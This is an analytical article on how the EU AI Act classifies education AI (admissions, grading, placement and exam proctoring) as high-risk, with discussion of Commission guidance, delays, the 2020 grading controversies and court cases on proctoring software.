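# AI in education as high-risk under the EU AI Act (Annex III, point 3)

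## What the law lists and what the listing requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules depend on what a system is for. It bans a few practices and places few or no duties on most AI software. "High-risk" systems fall between these two groups. Companies may sell them and institutions may use them, but only under special duties. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives exam scoring as an example. A system is high-risk either because of its role in a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. Point 3 of that annex covers education and vocational training.

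The duties fall on providers and deployers. The provider, usually a software company, develops a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, such as a school, university or examination body, uses the system under its own authority.

Point 3 has four entries. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, they cover AI systems meant to

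- (a) determine access or admission to educational and vocational training institutions, or assign people to them;
- (b) evaluate learning outcomes, including where those outcomes steer a person's learning;
- (c) assess the level of education that a person will receive or will be able to access;
- (d) monitor students during tests and detect prohibited behaviour.

The lawmakers gave their reasons for the listing in *Recital 56* of the preamble. Such systems may determine the course of a person's education and career, and therefore their ability to earn a living. Badly designed or used, they can also intrude on students, violate the right to education, and perpetuate past patterns of discrimination, for example against women, people with disabilities or people of certain ethnic origins. The livelihood argument applies directly to admissions and final grades, but only indirectly to exam monitoring,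 where the effect depends on what happens to a student after the software flags suspicious behaviour.

Exam monitoring was also added late. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had two entries, one for access and assignment and one for assessing students, including candidates in admission tests. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, reworded the second as the evaluation of learning outcomes. The European Parliament added the entries on the level of education and on prohibited behaviour during tests in its amendments of June 2023, and both are in the final law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed many of the Act's dates and procedures but did not change the wording of point 3. The Commission can still add uses to the annex or remove them by delegated act, subject to criteria that include the age of the people affected and their ability to opt out.

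### The classification test

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the fullest account of how to classify a system. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the obvious starting point for the national market surveillance authorities that will enforce it.

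To fall under point 3, software must first be an AI system, which the Act defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A spreadsheet that adds up marks by a fixed formula would normally not meet this definition, so point 3 would not apply to it.

A system's intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If that use matches one of the four entries, the system is presumed to be high-risk, even if no one has used it that way yet. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough on its own to avoid this. If the marketing presents a product as suitable for almost any use, and the documents do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as part of the intended purpose. It would do the same if the terms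 exclude a use such as grading but the provider's examples promote it.

Having a teacher make the final decision does not take a system off the Annex III list. As the European Commission reads Article 6, a system's purpose alone determines whether it matches a listed use, and human review does not change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing it meant a system was no longer high-risk. The reviewer's role can matter only as evidence that the software's own task is minor enough for an exception to apply.

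That exception is the filter in Article 6(3). A listed system escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the grade applied for. Scoring or ranking them would go too far.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already finished, without changing the conclusion.
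- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The statute can be read as requiring a system both to pose no significant risk and to meet one of the conditions. Under the Commission's draft, however, a system that meets a condition needs no separate assessment of risk, even though some risk may remain, but the conditions should be read narrowly in light of the words about material influence. A tool that produces a specific recommendation on an individual case is therefore not "preparatory", however early in the process it runs. If a product is split into harmless-looking modules whose joint output materially influences a decision, the Commission would classify the whole product as high-risk.

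A system that profiles people cannot use the filter. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance, reliability or behaviour. Predicting who will fail is profiling, though simply grouping people by age is not necessarily. The rule matters especially in education because most of the listed tools evaluate students. The European Commission notes that AI systems in education will often profile people, and that those that do remain high-risk even if they meet a filter condition. The rule also protects staff. The preamble mentions software that spots anomalies in a teacher's grading as a system that may qualify for the filter, but the Commission treats a comparable recruitment tool as profiling once it evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics.

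A provider decides for itself whether the filter applies. Before it releases the system, it must write down the intended purpose, the listed use the system matches, the condition it relies on and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. It must give this file to the authorities on request and enter the system in a public EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened that entry, so providers no longer have to publish a short summary of their grounds or name the countries where they sell the system. A school can still look up whether a vendor has used the filter, and on which condition, but the reasoning stays in the vendor's file. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, it can order corrections and impose penalties.

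### Duties, and the student's right

For a system that remains high-risk, the provider does most of the work, and does it before the system reaches a school. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set the requirements:

- **Risk management.** The provider identifies, tests for and reduces risks over the system's whole life, and considers whether it is likely to harm people under 18.
- **Data.** Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider examines them for bias.
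- **Records.** The system logs events automatically, and the provider keeps technical documentation.
- **Human oversight.** The design must let the person in charge understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.
- **Accuracy.** The provider states the level of accuracy in the instructions and secures the system against errors and attacks.

The provider also runs a quality management system. It then assesses its own conformity, signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in the EU database. No outside body inspects an education tool first. The European Parliament and Council note in the amending regulation that, among the uses in Annex III, independent assessment bodies are currently involved only for biometric systems. The Act therefore relies on later supervision to catch a provider that has assessed its own product too leniently. Small companies,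 which are common in educational software, may use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

The 2026 regulation allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or disability, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Providers already had this permission, and the same safeguards apply to deployers. A university that suspects its admissions software of disadvantaging disabled applicants can now use such data to check, though the new rule does not oblige it to.

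Article 26 gives deployers a shorter list of obligations. A school must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system makes or helps make decisions about people, the school must tell them that it is using the system. Public authorities must also register their use.

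Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services, which would include state schools and many private ones. Before first using a system, these deployers must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it will affect, what harm could follow, who will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They may reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers must use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

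Article 86 entitles a student to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a listed high-risk system, and it must have legal effects or affect the student to a similar degree, in a way the student considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused university place would seem to qualify easily, but a poor mark on one quiz probably would not. The article does not give the student a right to a new decision, and it does not cover systems exempted under the filter, since those are not high-risk.

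### When a school becomes the provider

Suppose a history teacher pastes thirty final essays into a general chatbot and asks for marks. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a system, expressly including a general-purpose one, if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Because the teacher works under the school's authority, the school could then have to meet every provider obligation listed above, from risk management to the declaration of conformity. Few schools could manage that, so teachers will often be advised not to use general chatbots for marking.

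The school's role depends largely on how the chatbot's maker describes the product in its documents. If the maker advertises it for every purpose and does not consistently exclude grading, then on the Commission's reading grading was always an intended purpose. The maker is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, and the school is only its deployer. If the maker has clearly excluded such uses, a school that grades with the chatbot has changed its purpose.

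The European Parliament and Council made the consequences more serious in 2026. The original maker must normally give a new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one, so a school that becomes the new provider of such a system isn't entitled to this help. It is not settled whether a single request from one teacher already "modifies" a system's purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

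### Dates, old systems and fines

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for everything in Annex III. High-risk systems in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards on how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise providers.

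The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rule and the main duties of providers and deployers. The student's right to an explanation is in another chapter and was not postponed. But that right applies only if a system is high-risk, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply before December 2027. The natural reading is that students cannot rely on the right before then either.

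Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The cut-off applies to the type and model of a system, not to each copy, so a company that sells its first licence for a grading program in November 2027 may go on selling the same design to new schools in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but other old systems have no such deadline. The Act does not define "public authority", so it is unclear how many state schools and universities the 2030 deadline covers. Educational software rarely goes years without an update, which may end the exemption sooner, but only if the update significantly changes the design.

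Breaches of the main provider and deployer duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and mid-sized companies. Article 99, which sets these limits, does not list the fundamental rights impact assessment among the duties they cover, so the penalty for skipping it depends mostly on national law. Member states also decide how far their authorities may fine public bodies, so a state school may face no fine at all. Enforcement is mainly national, but the Commission's AI Office supervises the provider of a system if that provider, or a company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. Schools that use such systems remain under national supervision.

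Most of the standards that caused the delay are still missing. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since delivered one standard, on quality management. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026. The rest were still in development. On 27 November, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure more transparency in how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

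The classification guidelines are late too. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out only on 19 May, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, adds that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final text had appeared by early December 2026. The draft predates the amending regulation, and its cut-off date for systems already on the market, 2 August 2026, is now wrong.

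## Admissions, grading and placement: how far the listing reaches

The first three entries of point 3 concern where a person studies, at what level and with what marks. They apply only in the context of "educational and vocational training institutions". In its draft guidelines, the European Commission interprets this phrase broadly to include early childhood education, schools, universities, vocational colleges and adult education, whether public or private, online or in person. These institutions normally have official accreditation or something equivalent, and may issue certificates. Software for training the teachers themselves is outside point 3, but may fall under the entries on employment.

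The examples in this table come from the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page on its AI Act help site:

| Entry | High-risk | Outside the listing | Listed, but exempt under the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Admission and assignment | A system that evaluates applications and transcripts to determine eligibility | A chatbot that answers questions about entry requirements | A tool that indexes, translates and organises application files |
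| (b) Learning outcomes | A tool that proposes grades for tests that count towards a final evaluation | A pronunciation coach whose feedback plays no part in grades | A calculator that works out the weighted average of a year's grades |
| (c) Level of education | A placement test that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | An app that suggests courses to students from their own interests and goals | A tool that drafts questions for an educator to ask when assessing a student's readiness |

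A provider whose product is outside the listing is also spared the paperwork and registration that the filter requires.

### Letter (a): who gets in

The clearest case is software that scores applicants for an admissions committee. The computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin began using an early example, GRADE, in 2013. It was a statistical model trained on the committee's past decisions to predict how likely the committee was to admit each doctoral applicant. Its developers reported that it cut the time spent reviewing files by at least 74%. The department stopped using it in 2020. Critics have objected that such a model repeats any bias in the earlier decisions. Although academics made every decision at Texas, a system like GRADE would still fall within the Act's high-risk listing.

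The European Commission interprets the listing as covering much more than scoring. Annex III refers only to assignment to institutions, but recital 56 refers to "institutions or programmes". The Commission follows the wider wording, so software that assigns students to courses within a university is covered too. It also includes tools that use income, expenses and family size to decide who is eligible for a scholarship, because it considers that financial help determines access. That reasoning is fair for students who cannot enrol without the money but weak for those who would enrol anyway.

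The Commission also lists systems that municipalities use to assign pupils to state schools by home address, catchment area, capacity and where their siblings go. It considers this profiling, so the filter is never available. It takes the same view of an employment agency's tool that matches applicants to apprenticeships by their qualifications and aptitude tests. Profiling is easier to see in the apprenticeship tool, which evaluates what people can do, than in a calculation of how far a child lives from a school. The Commission also does not address whether the software in either example is an AI system. It describes the apprenticeship tool as applying predefined eligibility criteria, and school-place software can work by fixed priority rules. Software that only executes such rules is normally not an AI system, so some local authorities may find that point 3 does not cover their school-place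 software.

The filter exempts tools that sort applications into categories such as undergraduate and international, flag duplicates, or check an admissions committee's past decisions for inconsistencies. Summaries are harder to classify. The Commission's draft would exempt software that extracts information from CVs, cover letters and transcripts and puts it into a usable format. A language model that condenses a personal statement to five lines arguably does the same, but it also determines what the committee reads. The draft denies the exemption to functions that structure or feed into outputs that materially influence an individual case, so a summary that replaces the statement would probably not be exempt. One that only helps staff find their way around the file might be.

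### Letter (b): marks that count

Letter (b) covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process" (quoted in Media and Learning, 2026). The European Commission limits this to summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification or comes at the end of a formal unit such as a term. It excludes formative assessment, which takes place alongside teaching to help the student improve.

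In its draft, the Commission treats three kinds of educational software as not high-risk: adaptive programs that adjust the difficulty of exercises, tutoring systems that give personal feedback, and analytics platforms that track students' engagement for their teachers. This is not obvious from the statute. Six months before the draft came out, the Rockefeller Institute (2025), a policy research centre in New York State, listed adaptive tutoring and learning analytics dashboards as high-risk uses.

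The Commission sets no minimum stakes for summative assessment. A tool that marks a quiz worth 2% of a course grade is high-risk because the mark counts towards the final evaluation. Even if a program chooses a nine-year-old's maths exercises every day for three years, it is not high-risk as long as nobody uses it for grading.

The profiling rule does not close this gap, because it removes the exemption only for systems already on the list. For example, a dashboard profiles every student when it predicts which of them are likely to fail. But if teachers use the predictions only to decide whom to help, the dashboard is not listed under the Commission's reading of letter (b), so the profiling rule does not make it high-risk.

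Software that students choose for themselves also falls outside the listing, unless it leads to a credential that public authorities recognise. The Commission gives language apps as an example, and the same would apply to a chatbot that a pupil consults for homework. Stan (2026) observes in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* that the Act regulates AI used on pupils, not AI used by them. Authorities worried about pupils' own use have taken other measures. Norway banned generative AI in primary schools in June 2026, and New York City followed with a one-year moratorium for about 600,000 children.

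Two of the Commission's filter examples for letter (b) are odd. The grade calculator works out a weighted average, which a spreadsheet can do without being an AI system. If it did more, such as correcting for a harsh marker, it would be evaluating students' performance, and the profiling rule would then probably block the filter. The other example is a tool that checks a teacher's draft exam for grammatical errors and ambiguous wording. It evaluates the exam and not the student, so it is hard to see why it is on the list. Because the Commission treats the tool as exempt under the filter rather than outside letter (b), its provider must document and register it.

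### One learning assistant, two classifications

A learning assistant for secondary-school chemistry might comment on exercises, explain mistakes and suggest what to revise. It is outside letter (b) as long as nobody uses its output for marks. If the company that sells it then adds a report at the end of each unit, with a grade and a list of strengths and weaknesses, and teachers consult these reports when they decide final grades, the assistant becomes high-risk. The European Commission classifies an almost identical example this way. The classification applies even if the feedback to students has not changed, and the report only has to inform the teacher's decision.

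If the company consistently rules out grading in its documents and a school grades with the reports anyway, the school may become the provider, as it may with a general chatbot. This is awkward for schools because a teacher who has read the reports all year cannot easily ignore them when setting final grades. A company that wants to stay outside the listing would do better to leave grades out of the reports than to rely on a disclaimer.

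An update can also change a product's classification without any decision by the school. In a November 2026 essay in Internet Policy Review, *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*, the doctoral researcher Biranchi Poudyal imagines a tool that a university approves only for preparing a lecturer's feedback. After an update, the tool proposes grades, gives reasons for them and uploads them once the lecturer clicks "Confirm". Poudyal argues that universities should require new academic approval whenever an update materially changes a tool's educational purpose, influence on assessment or human oversight.

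Poudyal also compares two Australian universities. Sydney prohibits AI-generated marks in summative assessment but permits approved tools for formative feedback, which is close to the Commission's position. Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate students' work if they review the output and remain responsible for the judgement. In the EU, a tool sold for this use would be high-risk whenever the work counted towards a grade, even with staff review.

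### Letter (c): the right level

The European Commission applies letter (c) to decisions about the level at which a person enters a programme and whether someone already in it moves up. Placement tests are the everyday example. A higher-stakes example is a classifier that recommends a placement and a level of support for pupils with special educational needs. It may draw on IQ tests, teachers' comments on behaviour, psychologists' reports and medical history. The Commission considers this classifier high-risk, even though staff can override its recommendations, because a wrong classification can harm a pupil's learning and long-term prospects.

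A learning companion that adapts to pupils with autism, dyslexia or ADHD is outside the high-risk listing. It enlarges text, reads aloud, and may allow breaks or extra time on assignments. The Commission discusses it under letter (b) and excludes it because it neither determines grades nor assesses learning. The exclusion would need reconsidering if the extra time applied to graded work.

Course recommenders are outside letter (c) when they serve students rather than institutions. The same software would be a placement tool if a university ran it on its own records to decide who may take advanced calculus. The filter example, the question-drafting tool, is less convincing. It uses data about a student's education and work experience to pick the topics on which an educator will examine that student. The Commission calls this preparatory and does not discuss whether it is profiling, but a tool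 that infers a person's probable weaknesses from their record is evaluating that person.

Some software that the Commission excludes from letter (b) can still fall under letter (c). The Commission includes in letter (c) systems that use a student's current knowledge to determine the most suitable course, programme or training module to follow next. Adaptive software does something very similar when it sends a pupil back to fractions. The Commission's readings of the two letters are compatible if letter (b) excludes changes of difficulty within a course and letter (c) covers moves between courses or levels. But a module can take a week or half a year, and the Commission does not say how large a step must be to fall under letter (c). A provider that has established that its product is purely formative therefore still has to check letter (c).

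### Does "evaluate" mean "grade"?

The best argument for the Commission's narrow reading of letter (b) is that a broader one would cover nearly every teaching program. Nearly all of them judge how a learner is doing and use the result to choose what comes next, as a pronunciation coach does with each sentence. They will often profile their users, and those that do could not use the filter. A vocabulary trainer that profiles its users would then need the same risk management, documentation and conformity assessment as software that decides who gets into medical school. While the Act was still a proposal, the European Edtech Alliance and SIIA, a trade association of software and information companies, warned that the burden would fall disproportionately on smaller firms and asked lawmakers to differentiate educational products by risk.

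Exam bodies and their suppliers also argue that drafting questions or spotting anomalies in marking does not carry the same risk as evaluating learners. The e-Assessment Association, a professional body, makes this point in *Not all AI in assessment is high risk*, its account of its reply to the 2026 consultation. It adds that regulated assessment already has examiner training, moderation, statistical monitoring, audit trails and appeals. Those controls are real, but they are strongest in formal examinations, where AI grading is high-risk on anyone's reading. If an adaptive program keeps a pupil on easier material, the pupil has no result to appeal against. Cost is a better argument for leaving classroom tools alone. Some in industry want the Commission to narrow the scope further. Business groups said that even this draft risks covering too many systems, according to Borak (2026) in *Draft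 EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*.

By contrast, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation, wants AI-powered formative assessment to be classed as high-risk, like summative assessment, arguing that it can significantly influence what students learn. In its reply, summarised in CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the organisation also objects to examples in which human oversight seems to take a system out of the high-risk class, because people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. The same worry applies to formative tools, because a teacher with thirty pupils has little time to question the path the software sets for each of them.

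The wording of the statute gives this side a good deal of support. Letter (b) refers to steering the learning process and does not contain the word "summative". The European Commission omits the reference to steering when it paraphrases letter (b) at the start of its chapter on education. In paragraph 221 it then lists the purposes an evaluation may serve, including recommending remedial modules, adaptive resources or more advanced content. Three paragraphs later it excludes adaptive learning systems and tutors. Its only textual justification is one sentence saying that the limit follows from the words "evaluate learning outcomes".

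The settled meaning of "learning outcomes" in EU education policy offers a better defence than the Commission's, although the Act does not adopt it: what a person knows, understands and can do on completion of a learning process. In that sense, a program that checks a pupil halfway through the process is not evaluating an outcome, and the steering phrase would refer to end-of-unit results that decide what the pupil does next. Article 3 of the Act defines "AI system", "intended purpose" and "profiling", but not "learning outcomes". Del Pozzo Schneider and Pandit (2025) had already complained about undefined terms and uncertain scope in *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation*, a reply to an earlier consultation that concentrated on point 3.

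Recital 56 can support either a narrow or a broad reading of the listing. It refers to effects on people's careers and livelihoods, a rationale that fits final grades much better than daily exercises. It also mentions systems that materially influence the level of education a person receives, and software that steers a pupil's learning for years may do that without issuing a grade.

On balance, the Commission reaches a sensible result for the pronunciation coach, but its reasoning is weak for software that a school makes compulsory and that decides when a pupil may move on. Its own definition of summative assessment could solve this, because it includes assessment at the end of a formal unit as well as assessment that leads to a grade. A test that closes a unit and automatically decides whether the pupil goes on to harder material could therefore be summative, even if nobody records a mark.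 If the final guidelines said so, the steering phrase would have some effect and ordinary feedback tools would still fall outside the listing.

### What went wrong in 2020

The best-known failures of automated grading date from the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments and exam bodies cancelled exams. In England, the exams regulator Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have achieved and a ranking of the students in each subject. For larger groups, its model did not use the teachers' grades. It predicted how many students at a school should get each grade from the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for the new cohort's prior attainment, and assigned those grades in rank order. Where a school had five or fewer students in a subject, the teachers' grades stood, and in groups of up to about fifteen they counted in part.

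When students received their A-level results on 13 August 2020, 39.1% of grades were lower than their teachers had proposed, and about 3.5% were lower by two grades or more. The rule for small groups helped private schools, which more often have small classes. The proportion of A and A* grades at these schools rose by 4.7 percentage points from the previous year, compared with 2.0 points at state comprehensives. Ofqual defended the model as a correction for generous grading by teachers. It also maintained that the process involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff took part. After four days of protest, it gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

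The International Baccalaureate, which awards a school-leaving diploma worldwide, calculated grades for more than 170,000 students that summer. It combined marked coursework, teachers' predictions and each school's past results. In August, Norway's data protection authority gave notice that it intended to order the organisation to correct the grades. It considered them unfair and inaccurate under data protection law because they partly reflected the results of earlier students at the same school. The organisation then raised some grades and lowered none.

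Both models evaluated learning outcomes in a clearly summative way, so they would match letter (b) on any reading, even with the staff involvement that Ofqual pointed to. It is much less clear whether either was an AI system under Article 3, and the Act does not apply in England in any case. Ofqual's designers chose the formula, and the program filled in its values from past results. The Commission's separate 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude basic data processing and simple statistical prediction, and Ofqual's model looks closer to those than to machine learning. The International Baccalaureate published less about its method, so its model is harder to judge.

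It is also uncertain whether the listing covers other simple models. CADE reports that CDT Europe opposes suggestions to remove systems that use linear or logistic regression from Annex III. These standard methods predict a number or a probability from a weighted combination of inputs, and GRADE, the Texas admissions model, used logistic regression. If the Commission adopted such an exclusion, GRADE would not be high-risk but a language model that gave the same advice would be, even though the difference would not matter to an applicant.

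The 2020 cases support both sides of the dispute over formative tools. The harm came from final results, which is where the Commission has drawn the line. But an adaptive program can also make the underlying mistake of judging a student by the record of others. In August 2020 thousands of students saw their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' expectations. Pupils on individual learning paths do not all receive results at once, so the same kind of error would be much harder to notice.

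Direct evidence on feedback tools is less worrying. A 2024 study by Steiss and colleagues, described in Internet Policy Review, compared human and ChatGPT feedback on 200 secondary-school essays. Human feedback was better on four of five dimensions, including accuracy and the choice of what to prioritise, but the differences were fairly small, and the models have improved a great deal since. This supports the view that feedback alone is a modest risk, since a student can ignore a poor comment but not a poor grade. However, the study measured only the quality of the comments, not whether students who received them learned less or ended up in lower classes.

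An AI grader can agree with human markers on most scripts and still mark down pupils who write in a second language, so high average agreement does not rule out harm. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk grader will have to examine its data for such bias. Under the Commission's reading of letter (b), that duty will not apply to the provider of an AI tutor that makes the same errors and uses the results to choose a pupil's next lesson.

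## Exam monitoring: the disputes and the evidence

Letter (d) concerns proctoring software, which monitors people taking a test and reports suspected cheating. Students and universities were in court over it before the Commission proposed the Act.

A remote exam usually starts with an identity check. The student shows an ID card to the webcam, and some programs compare the student's face with a stored photo. Many also make the student film the desk or the room. A lockdown browser then blocks other websites, printing and copying. During the exam, the software records and looks for anything unusual. According to a University of Amsterdam manual from June 2020, the program Proctorio recorded the screen, webcam, sound and keystrokes, and looked for students who often turned away from the screen, left the picture, used a phone, opened forbidden tabs, or typed much more or less than others. The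 court ruling discussed in *Annotatie bij Hof Amsterdam 1 juni 2021* (Eskens, 2021) quotes this manual. The software flags each hit to show a human reviewer where to look. The university, not the software, then decides whether the student cheated.

Online proctoring predates the pandemic. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, published a white paper on it in 2016, according to *Nieuwe manier van tentamensurveillance* (2020), an article in a Dutch journal of internet law. Demand rose sharply when universities closed their buildings in spring 2020. By that June, at least ten Italian universities were using online proctoring or planning to, according to *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021), an article by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. Some institutions have since stopped using it. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (AUAS) did so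 from the academic year 2022–23, except for students whose programme requires them to study abroad, according to AUAS's *Online Proctoring*.

### Which tests, and which tools

The European Commission reads letter (d) as covering supervised tests that count towards a grade, whether students sit them at home or in a hall. The software may work live or analyse a recording afterwards, but it is covered only if it both monitors students and detects prohibited behaviour. A camera system used to detect phones in an exam hall is therefore high-risk, while one used to detect bullying in the cafeteria is outside letter (d), though it may fall under the separate entry on biometrics.

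A lockdown browser that blocks a fixed list of functions is normally not an AI system, and neither is a video call in which a lecturer watches the students. Other cases are less clear. Bocconi University (2025) tells students that it may check network logs from exams for use of unauthorised AI tools. The Act probably does not apply if the software only matches web addresses against a list, but letter (d) probably applies if it infers from traffic patterns who is cheating.

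The Commission excludes plagiarism checks of homework and essays from letter (d) because nobody monitors students while they do that work. The draft's section on letter (d) does not mention detectors of AI-written text. By the same reasoning, a detector that a university runs on a take-home essay is outside letter (d). One built into exam software to check answers as students type them under supervision is probably inside it. A separate detector that a lecturer runs on exam answers a week later is harder to place, since it detects but does not monitor.

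This boundary follows the wording of letter (d), but it is a poor guide to harm, because a false accusation over an essay can hurt a student as much as one over an exam. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors labelled more than half of the essays as AI-written, but they rarely mislabelled essays by American schoolchildren. Those detectors are now out of date, but under the draft the provider of a current one has no duty to test for such bias, and a student wrongly accused because of its output cannot use the Act's right to an explanation. The student can still rely on data protection law and the university's own appeal procedure.

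### Two doubtful exemptions

The Commission gives two examples of exam tools that fall under letter (d) but that the filter exempts from high-risk status. One checks during a test whether the person at the keyboard is the registered candidate, using face recognition if necessary. The Commission calls this a procedural task because a human proctor decides whether the student may continue. That is defensible, since comparing two faces does not evaluate anyone's behaviour or ability and so is not obviously profiling. However, if the software cannot find a student's face, the student may lose exam time before any proctor steps in. And if the check is part of a product that also looks for cheating, the Commission's rule on combined systems should make the whole product high-risk.

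The Commission's other example is much weaker. A proctor sees a student look away repeatedly or type in an odd pattern, and asks an AI system to "confirm or deny" the suspicion. The system, trained on known cases of cheating, analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports whether they are consistent with cheating. The Commission considers that this merely improves the result of a "previously completed human activity".

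But the proctor's suspicion only starts an inquiry, and the report helps determine whether that inquiry goes ahead, so the proctor has not yet completed an activity. Software that can reject a suspicion can reverse the proctor's conclusion, whereas the usual example for this condition is software that polishes a finished text. The profiling rule is an even bigger obstacle, because a system that judges from a person's behaviour whether they are cheating is evaluating behaviour and reliability. According to Reclaim Your Face's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams*, Italy's data protection authority treated similar analysis as profiling in its decision on Bocconi University.

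The software in the example analyses only students whom a human has already singled out, and it may clear some of them. Those are good reasons to prefer this design, but they concern human involvement, which the Commission says cannot change what a system is for. The Commission classifies almost the same analysis as high-risk when the software starts it automatically. If the example stays in the final guidelines, a vendor could try to avoid the high-risk duties by adding a button that the proctor presses to start the analysis.

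### What each side wants

The University of Amsterdam argued in court that students would fall behind without online exams, and that widespread cheating, for instance by sharing answers in WhatsApp groups, would devalue their degrees. It also stressed that a person always checks the flagged material. The University of Erfurt in Germany cites student demand. Its *Software-supported monitoring for electronic remote exams* reports that only a few students chose a supervised room on campus or a later exam over a monitored exam at home. Exams at home are easier to access for students who live far away, and the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences recognises this in its exception.

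Vendors say the problem is how institutions introduce the software. Constructor Tech's *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined* (2026) argues that Italian regulators have objected only to using biometric monitoring without a proper legal basis. The company sells a proctoring product, but its reading of the Italian decisions is reasonable.

Students object to cameras and recordings in their homes, and fear that an innocent movement will look like cheating. Legal scholars Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues (2023) make a broader complaint in *From data subjects to data suspects*, that monitoring treats students as suspects. The Dutch Racism and Technology Center adds that face detection works less well for people with dark skin.

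Some critics wanted a ban. The University of Amsterdam's student council asked the courts to prohibit Proctorio unless the student representatives or the individual students agreed to it. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of rights groups, campaigned for an EU-wide ban on biometric mass surveillance and took up the Bocconi case as part of this work. That ban might have stopped face recognition in exams, but not lockdown browsers or most screen monitoring. The Act permits exam monitoring under the high-risk duties, except for any part that infers emotions.

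### Amsterdam, Milan and Erfurt

The courts and regulators in these cases applied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which still applies alongside the AI Act. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

A judge rejected the Amsterdam students' request in June 2020, and the appeal court did the same on 1 June 2021. The appeal court accepted that the university needed to hold online exams during the closure and to prevent fraud in them. It found that the students had not shown that a workable alternative existed for every type of exam. The students suspected that Proctorio used face recognition and tracked eye movements, but they offered no concrete evidence, and the court refused to treat the possibility as a fact. It also held that ordinary video of a student is not sensitive data merely because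 it may reveal the student's ethnic origin or religion.

This was a request for an interim order, so the court did not examine the software in depth. Eskens, a law lecturer at a different university, VU Amsterdam, thinks the court too easily equated a human invigilator with continuous monitoring by software. She also thinks the university weakened its case by defending proctoring for exams that mainly test whether students can reproduce knowledge, since such exams should be rare after the first year. But she considers several of the students' privacy arguments weak and suspects that discrimination, which nobody raised in the case, would have been a stronger ground.

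By contrast, in a case with different facts, the Italian regulator fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 in September 2021. A student had complained about Respondus, a program that combined a lockdown browser with webcam monitoring. The university had not informed students properly and had no legal basis for processing their biometric data. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, also lists breaches of the rules on impact assessments and data transfers outside the EU. According to Constructor Tech, court proceedings later reduced the fine to €150,000.

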